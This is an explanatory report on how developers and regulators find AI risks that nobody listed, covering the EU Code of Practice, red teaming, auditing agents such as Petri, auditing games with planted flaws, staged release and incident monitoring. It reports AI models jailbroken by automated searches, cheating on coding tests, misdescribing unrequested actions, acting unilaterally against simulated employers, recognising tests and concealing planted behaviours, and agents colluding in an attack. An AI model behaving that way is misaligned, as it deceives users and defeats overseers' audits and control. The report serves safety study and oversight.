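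Signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its life, including after release. They must also repeat the full process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar past assessments were. A company that has often overlooked serious risks should therefore leave a wider margin, though the Code doesn't specify how wide.

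### Who inside the company must look

A duty assigned to a whole company can easily be neglected because no particular person is responsible for it. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore requires signatories to say who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors the process has no responsibility for research or products. The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, computing power and information.

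The last item would have mattered before the Hugging Face attack, when the leaders responsible for incidents at OpenAI hadn't heard about the agents' message board. A company that names a responsible executive also needs to tell her what its engineers have found.

The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026 because the rules were unclear. The guidance concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, because that is where clarification is most needed, and provides a checklist.

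### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to enforce them, demand documents and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

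The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

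These steps are early, since a request for information comes before any formal finding that a company broke the rules. The reported topics don't show whether the Office is checking how companies search for risks that aren't on their lists. A regulator can more easily ask about incidents and missing documents than about a risk that a company failed to think of.

### What a company could have foreseen

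The law rarely holds people responsible for failing to prevent something that nobody could have expected. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed after spinal injections because disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The Court of Appeal decided in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) that the hospital had not been negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 didn't know of the danger. By the time of the judgment a textbook had warned of it, and a hospital that ignored the warning could not have used the same defence.

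The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has a limit of this kind. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", as quoted in guidance for medical device makers from the consultancy Emergo by UL. An effect that nobody has conceived of is neither actual nor foreseeable. A risk could still qualify through the models' reach, but a company can hardly assess an effect it cannot describe.

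The word "reasonably" sets a standard that doesn't depend on what a particular company knew. If researchers have published a risk, a developer will find it hard to argue that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. So the limit should excuse companies for few risks other than those nobody had thought of. A developer caught out by emergent misalignment in 2024 would have had a good defence, which it would not have today because researchers have since published the risk.

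In between, it isn't obvious how many papers a reasonable developer would read, or whether a warning on an obscure blog counts. A company can help its case by recording how it drew up its risk list and whom it asked. The Code broadens the standard slightly, because signatories accept that they should project current trends in AI when identifying risks, and can't limit themselves to harms that have already happened.

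### What companies promise to do

Most leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% on a criterion means a framework meets it to the highest possible standard.

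All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on one criterion, identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the 12 committed to a process for discovering types of risk it hadn't already identified.

| Company | All criteria | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
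| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Neglecting unknown risks has little effect on a company's overall ranking. The criterion for unknown risks is one of three parts of the risk identification score, alongside classifying known risks and modelling how they could cause harm, and risk identification makes up a quarter of the total. The scores in the last column therefore mostly reflect how well companies handle known risks.

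The graders read only the frameworks, so a low score doesn't prove that a company isn't looking for unlisted risks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research it published in 2022, but received no credit because the graders couldn't tell whether it still did this. They also assessed whether a company had made a promise, not whether the promise was any good. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest. Anthropic's grades are already out of date because it rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

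Even so, the near-zero scores are hard to attribute to strict grading, because the same graders gave up to 75% for other practices. Only Anthropic earned that score for having an executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored zero. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score at most 10% for unknown risks.

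Companies may have a legal reason to promise little in their frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer that promises to search for unknown risks can be fined if it doesn't. Signatories to the EU Code must do open-ended testing for each systemic risk they identify, whatever they promise in their own frameworks.

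## Finding unlisted risks by exploring the model

HAZOP and STPA start from a description of a system, so they can miss whatever the description leaves out. Open-ended testing can start from the system itself. Testers use it, follow up anything odd, and don't decide beforehand what will count as a finding. The EU Code requires some of this, but only for risks a company has already identified. Exploration can turn up behaviour that nobody specified, though somebody still has to recognise it as a problem.

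### Free exploration by experts

The simplest method is to let skilled people explore a model however they like. A scripted test of the pharmacy chatbot checks only whether it gives the correct dose. A pharmacist asking about the same dose might also notice that the chatbot recommends the most expensive brand, and then work out when it does so.

Exploration can also reveal abilities that no test question covers. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to act as an assistant, the model continued whatever text it received. A few people who used this version as a writing aid, including the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, reportedly found that it could identify them from their drafts. These are anecdotes, and a well-known author is easier to identify than most people. But the ability could help a scammer link an anonymous account to a real name, and a tester who asked only exam questions would have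 had no reason to look for it.

But an expert's impression is hard to repeat and easy to overrule. OpenAI overruled its expert testers' doubts about an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It could have tested those doubts quickly, for instance by counting how often the old and new versions praised the same bad business plan.

Companies can also use larger numbers of less specialised people. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowd workers to try to make a model behave badly in conversation, using any topics and tactics they chose. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, which drew out everything from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Because the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the exercise was less likely to reveal harm that arises when nobody is trying to cause it. The number of conversations also makes them hard to review, since one person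 spending two minutes on each would need about 1,300 hours to read them all.

### Questions written by a model

Language models can take over some of this work. In an early example from 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had models write the test questions. The researchers described a trait, such as a wish to avoid being shut down. A language model then wrote many questions that someone with the trait would answer differently from someone without it, and a second model helped discard the poor ones. The researchers put the remaining questions to models of different sizes, with different amounts of training on human feedback.

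Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. More training on human feedback made some tendencies worse, including the stated wish to avoid shutdown.

Yu and colleagues count this as one of the two benchmarks they found that reached unknown unknowns. The other let several models interact, which can reveal herd behaviour that no model shows alone. Calling this one a test for unknown unknowns seems generous, because the researchers chose the traits, even though the question wording and the results were open. The finding that flattery grows with model size was new and useful, but somebody had already thought of asking about flattery. The answers were also stated preferences, which are weak evidence of how a model would behave.

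A discovery like this helps only if other testers add the risk to their lists. OpenAI hadn't added flattery to its list when it updated GPT-4o more than two years later.

### Searching for varied attacks

A program that searches only for successful attacks tends to find one trick and repeat it. Diversity-driven search avoids this by rewarding variety as well as success. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models.

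Their program keeps an archive, which is a grid of 10 types of harm by 10 styles of attack. The types of harm include self-harm and criminal planning, and the styles include role play and deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
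2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, changing first the type of harm and then the style. The program discards rewrites that are too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that produced the more unsafe answer gets the place.

For example, a role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelled prompt about fraud. The full method, which borrows between cells in this way, found more successful attacks than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch.

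After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two small Llama models from Meta, and 98% worked against two other small models. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, since the models date from 2023 and 2024. The comparisons between versions of the method are more informative. Removing the check for similar prompts raised the success rate against one Llama model from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike, so judging by success rate alone would have meant choosing the worse search.

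The researchers also trained that model to refuse the attacks. They ran the search 15 times, used 12 of the resulting archives for training, and kept the 300 prompts in the other three for testing. The success rate on those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. The test prompts were new to the model, but they came from searches against the model before it was retrained, so testing on them did not reveal the weaknesses that the new search found.

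Only the wording of the attacks is open-ended in this method. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the grid's features and categories are "pre-defined and fixed". If the grid has no row for users who become dependent on a chatbot, the program can fill all 100 cells without producing any prompts about it. The search is therefore a good way to test listed risks that haven't been tested yet, but it can't be expected to add new risks to the list.

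### Letting a model invent the tasks

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search that has more freedom because it doesn't use a grid. One model acts as scientist and another as subject, though the same model can play both roles. The program starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist looks at a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as computer code with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. The program finds the most similar tasks already in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them. The subject then attempts each remaining task several times. The program records tasks the subject consistently solves as capabilities and tasks it consistently fails as failures.

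With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for roughly 10 cents each. They covered puzzles, programming, mathematics, law and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

About a fifth of proposals still counted as new at the end of the run, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. The search was therefore far from exhausted, and Lu and colleagues accept that it hadn't fully uncovered what GPT-4o can do.

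They also found that repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, and suggest that each model has a stable "signature". But the runs may be similar because the scientist tends to propose the same kinds of tasks. Two runs with the same scientist are like two red teams that have read the same papers, so their agreement is poor evidence that they missed little.

No list of risks limits this search, but the scientist's idea of what is interesting does, and so does the scoring, which records whether the subject completed the task but not whether that ability is worrying. If the scientist asked for a letter persuading a lonely widower to move his savings, a brilliant letter would enter the archive as a capability, just as solving a Sudoku puzzle would.

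Even simple scoring can go wrong. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' scores, but were slightly lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One answer that Lu and colleagues chose to show as a success looks like a mistake. The task described an object that has a square base with a triangular top when seen from the front, and a rectangle with a triangular top when seen from the side. This is most naturally a block with a pyramid on it, but GPT-4o described a pyramid standing flat on the ground, and the researchers present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

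### Auditing agents

Some harms occur only after a long exchange, or when a model has tools and its situation appears unmonitored. Building a realistic test for such harms by hand can take days. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool, uses three models to automate most of this work.

A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation. In one seed, a hospital patient believes his doctor is poisoning him through a drip. An auditor model plays the patient and talks to the target model over many turns. In other seeds, the auditor also invents company files, email accounts and the results of the target's actions. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or encouraging a delusion. Researchers read the transcripts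 with the most worrying scores.

The conversation is open-ended, so an auditor can follow up on an answer the researcher didn't expect. The seeds and the judge's dimensions are fixed in advance, though users can change both.

The first release had 111 seeds and 36 dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds in January. In May, Anthropic released a third version and handed the project to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. This version can be combined with Bloom, which tests one chosen behaviour in more depth. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri now has more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, and a full audit typically takes a few hours.

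In the January results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or helping with misuse. xAI's Grok 4 stood out because it often took unrequested actions and then misdescribed them when asked. Anthropic was testing its own models against competitors', but it used auditors from two companies and judges from three, which reduces the risk of favouritism. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour. A developer could halve its deception score by adding enough unrelated seeds.

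Petri can also help explain a behaviour by suggesting hypotheses that researchers can check with controlled tests. In Anthropic's first pilot, researchers found models reporting their simulated employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. They read the transcripts, guessed at four factors that might matter, and varied them one at a time. Models were much more likely to act on their own when they had an independent role in the scenario, and less likely when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some tried to report a company for dumping water into the sea even though the water was clean according to the documents.

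The ideas still came mostly from people. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations. Newer models may do better, but in January 2026 Anthropic's researchers still said of their work on seeds, "Most of our time goes into generating a wide-ranging list" of behaviours and scenarios. The new seeds included collusion between AI agents, about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The list was successful here, but only because someone had thought of collusion.

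Anthropic warned in 2026 that models can sometimes recognise a test, so a clean result can make them look safer than they are. More realistic tests reduce this problem. Better-written seeds and a filter for implausible messages cut signs of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. This raised a measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, so most still didn't pass. Realism can also hide a fault. Anthropic found that some models overlooked an opportunity to misbehave when the auditor had buried it in ordinary paperwork, and the resulting clean score doesn't show whether a model would have declined the opportunity if it had noticed it.

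### Recognising a harm that nobody listed

All these methods can produce behaviour that nobody expected. But a judge model, a scoring program or a researcher must eventually assess whether a result matters, usually by comparing it with the list of known harms that exploration was meant to go beyond.

A program can estimate how new a behaviour is by measuring its distance from earlier ones, as Lu and colleagues do with tasks, but nobody has a similar measure of how harmful an unfamiliar behaviour is. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot starts to end its late-night conversations by asking customers to come back tomorrow and tell it how they slept. A judge that scores wrong doses and leaked records will pass every transcript. A program that looks for new behaviour may flag it, along with many harmless oddities such as frequent semicolons. A psychologist who was shown those transcripts might see at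 once that lonely customers could become dependent on the chatbot.

Petri includes broad scoring dimensions, such as "concerning", that are meant to catch unanticipated behaviour. This is better than having only specific dimensions, but the judge model then has to decide what counts as concerning. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini gave consistently milder scores than other judges, and GPT-5 was more lenient towards OpenAI's models than other judges were. Anthropic warns that a judge may miss subtle faults and flag harmless behaviour. A broader definition of "concerning" would catch more of the subtle faults, but it would also send more harmless transcripts to human reviewers.

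People also fail to recognise risks. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue before the Hugging Face attack knew about the agents' unauthorised activity but didn't realise how dangerous it was.

With a general definition of harm, a judge could assess any strange behaviour by asking who would be worse off if it happened a million times. This question would probably catch the late-night chatbot, but the answer can depend on facts that are in no transcript. Watching Thomas Midgley demonstrate his refrigerant could not have shown anyone what it would do to the ozone layer. Similarly, a judge could interpret a behaviour correctly and still pass it if it harms people through a mechanism that nobody understands yet.

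Testers can narrow the search for unlisted risks by looking for what training has changed in a model, without first deciding what is harmful. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare another model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method identified the subject of the training much more accurately than methods that only questioned the model. A tester who learns that training has changed how a model treats anxious customers knows to look for problems there, even if nobody had listed that risk. But the comparison needs an earlier version of the model, and it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

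Developers can also keep the transcripts. If someone identifies a new harm next year, a judge can search this year's conversations for it in an afternoon. The company may be unable to reverse the earlier release, but it would learn whether the model already showed the behaviour and which of its other models to check.

### Planting a flaw to measure detection

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers can instead plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to look for it, which is called an auditing game.

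In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the supposed faults of reward models, programs that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned, for instance, to put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong, and to conceal why. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal numbers and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

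Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team without inside access did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, and outside auditors often have little. But only one team failed, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game in which conversation alone was also not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

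Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 56 models for testing AI investigators. They took copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. Because many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, they also trained every copy not to, again in two ways.

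The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a method of altering the target's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
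| Conversation and automatic tests that supply the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation and automatic tests that make the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automatic tests that make the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use another model to write many varied prompts. They also take the target out of its usual role, in which it has learned not to confess to planted behaviours. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An investigator that could only converse with the target rarely found this behaviour, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When a tool made the target write the user's messages, the target wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts against two versions of the model.

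These gains depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. In the easiest group, which had learned from documents, the best tool succeeded 87% of the time. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose flaw arises naturally.

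How strongly a clean audit suggests that a model has no hidden flaw depends on the auditor's detection rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 35.5% of flaws, a clean result lowers that chance only to 39%. If the auditor finds 87%, it lowers the chance to about 12%, and if the auditor finds 22%, to 44%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes a clean audit without a detection rate.

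The benchmark also illustrates the recognition problem. One model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery, a more familiar fault, and missed the planted behaviour. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests visible to it. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to competitive programming, but investigators responded with general questions about puzzles.

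Other people's suggestions can also narrow a search. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those who had none. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. With the summaries, correct identifications rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts for a model that agreed with users' mistakes, but fell from 60 to 37 for a model that withheld information to protect animals. Petri's default seeds concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which none of the planted behaviours quite matched. It would be safer to let investigators explore first and read the suggestions afterwards.

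### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. A flaw that emerges over months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly and so be harder to detect. This difference matters most for tools that read a model's internals, but a planted flaw may also show up more often in conversation, because the researchers trained the model until it displayed the flaw reliably.

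Natural flaws can also be easier to find than the ones in these models, which were specially trained to deny them. A model may not try to hide a natural flaw, and GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was obvious to many users. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably find more flaws too, so the success rates are a poor guide to what the best current auditors can find.

The game is easier than a real audit. The investigator knows that its target has a hidden behaviour, so it never has to decide whether to stop looking. It also gets ten guesses and isn't penalised if nine are wrong. In a real audit, a company that received ten warnings about every new model, most of them false, might soon ignore them.

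A more basic difference is that someone has to think of a flaw before planting it. All 14 behaviours were on the researchers' list, and a judge model checked each guess against the right answer. High scores would show that an investigator can find a flaw that is unlisted for the investigator but known to somebody else, not that it could recognise a harm nobody has conceived of. Llama 3.3 also has faults of its own that the researchers didn't remove, but an investigator would get no credit for discovering one.

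Natural faults that people have already found would make a more realistic test. A developer could give an auditor an old model, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, and see whether the auditor finds the fault. But if the auditor is an AI with recent training data, that data probably includes reports of the episode, which would spoil the result. Developers could avoid this by using faults they found internally and haven't published, and by giving auditors the model as it was before anyone noticed the fault.

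## Finding unlisted risks after release

An auditor might hold a few thousand conversations with a model before its release. After release, users may hold millions a day, for purposes the auditor did not anticipate. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily, though someone would still have to notice them.

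Real-world use also reveals harms that depend on the people and institutions around the model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They linked the harm more often to misuse, weak governance or the setting than to a defect in the model. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls in their class. The girls had never used the app, so a test of the app's effects on its users would have missed the harm to them.

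In another case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The detector's error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional because the two people classifying each incident agreed only moderately on its causes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

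On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explains what the company had tested.

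Before releasing an update, OpenAI tested the model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the model.

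The model did well on the prepared questions and in the A/B test, and OpenAI trusted these results over some expert testers' sense that it was slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style.

The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test figures were weaker evidence than they looked because the test counted the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and a test based on their ratings will record an improvement. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't come from those ratings.

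Users' complaints revealed the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also said that faults such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It seems to have kept at least part of that promise, since deception was among the reasons it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the following year.

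Sycophancy was already a known risk. Researchers had measured it in language models in 2022, OpenAI's staff had discussed it as a risk of GPT-4o, and the company had discouraged it in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. But none of the tests that the update had to pass covered sycophancy, so it was unlisted for that evaluation. If the Model Spec is treated as OpenAI's risk list, sycophancy could be called untested instead. Either way, OpenAI already knew enough to write a test for it.

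But OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The same flattery could therefore do more damage, which the company learned by watching how people used the product.

### Staged release and the time it takes to notice

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's A/B test was one such stage. The general release was too fast to serve as much of a stage, because everyone had the update by Friday and OpenAI didn't recognise the problem until Sunday.

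Suppose a company releases a model to 1% of a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, and the model causes some harm once in a million conversations. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 100,000 conversations a day, that takes 30 days. A full release would shorten this to about seven hours.

The company also has to recognise a harm when it sees one. Perhaps only one case in ten leads to a complaint that somebody understands, and staff may dismiss these complaints as oddities and investigate only after the fifth. The table gives the time needed for a 95% chance of reaching each point.

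| What has to happen | Release to 1% | Full release | Expected cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, if staff recognise every case | 30 days | 7 hours | 3 |
| Five cases, if staff recognise every case | 92 days | 22 hours | 9 |
| One recognised case, if staff recognise one in ten | 300 days | 3 days | 30 |
| Five recognised cases, if staff recognise one in ten | 2.5 years | 9 days | 92 |

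The last column is the same for both kinds of release, so the same number of people are harmed before the company notices. A staged release reduces the number harmed afterwards. If staff take ten days to investigate and withdraw the model, they can expect one more case at 1% and a hundred more at full release.

Few companies would keep a model at 1% for 300 days. A more realistic two-week stage would cover 1.4 million conversations, enough to reliably reveal a harm only if it occurs at least once in about 470,000 conversations. This assumes that the first group resembles everyone else. OpenAI's promised changes include an "alpha" phase for volunteers, but people who sign up to try new software may include few of those most likely to come to harm, such as people in a mental health crisis.

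### Grouping conversations without reading them

No team can read 10 million conversations a day, and most users would not want their conversations read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns across conversations instead. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Normally, the system discards small groups, and another model removes groups whose descriptions reveal private information. Analysts then browse the remaining groups on a map or in a hierarchy.

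In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a service could process 10 million a day for about $5,000.

Anthropic's staff used Clio to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were part of a spam operation. The staff also found accounts reselling access to Claude. They discovered that Anthropic's own safety filters had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

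Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a way to discover "unknown unknowns", but their examples are mostly new instances of listed problems. Anthropic's rules already banned coordinated spam and resold access. Before the 2024 US elections, staff searched for harms they hadn't anticipated, but most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which the rules also banned. The Dungeons & Dragons error would have been harder to foresee, though it did little damage.

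The search for mistakes in the filters also depended on a judge. The researchers compared the filters' decisions with a Claude model's scores, which they treated as correct. The comparison could not have revealed a harm that both the model and the filters missed.

Clio is a poor tool for finding rare harms because it looks for patterns across many conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group small enough to discard. With that cutoff, Clio would need about 50 million conversations to keep a group for a harm that occurs once in a million, even if it put every case together.

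For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Users therefore have less privacy in this work than in Anthropic's general research. Even full access to conversations would not show what people did after they closed the chat.

### What incident databases collect

Outsiders can't see a company's conversations, but they can collect reports of harms that become public. The AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and public submissions, had numbered its entries up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software takes in more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out events in which AI caused harm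 or plausibly could have. The monitor had identified about 18,100 such events by early October 2026, and the OECD accepts that these are probably only a subset of the total.

These totals are a bad measure of how much harm AI does. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that he and the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because he had decided to work back through local news there. One entry was about a wrongful arrest in 2021. Another was about an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. That entry appeared more than a year after the attempt. If the allegation is true, the model was reinforcing delusions about four weeks before the flawed update.

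Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a rising count of AI incidents could mean that people report more of the incidents that occur, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that news coverage over-represents large companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents will attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which may make these gaps worse.

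Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but they estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases must come from three entries that each describe many people. One of those entries draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company's own figures can therefore show far more about the scale of a harm than individual news stories.

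Few laws require companies to report such figures. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The two state laws apply to a handful of developers and to extreme events, and none of the three requires the authorities to publish the reports.

These biases matter less for lengthening a risk list than for measuring harm, because a single entry is enough to show that a harm belongs on the list. Atherton's batch contains 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers, and the makers of the pharmacy chatbot could read them all in an afternoon. Harms that never reach the news are a more serious problem for the makers.

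### Reports from outsiders

Researchers and users can also report a flaw directly to the developer. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do.

Software companies have well-established ways to receive reports of problems in their products, including bug bounties, which pay people who find security flaws. These arrangements are less developed for AI. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI companies adopt a standard report form, accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also proposed a system for sharing reports with everyone affected, since a flaw in one company's model may also exist in other companies'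 models.

The range of flaws that a company accepts reports about matters most for unlisted risks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' reporting policies, notes that new types of flaw can cause incidents before the policies mention them. A reporting programme that accepts only the types it names will turn away reports of anything its authors didn't think of.

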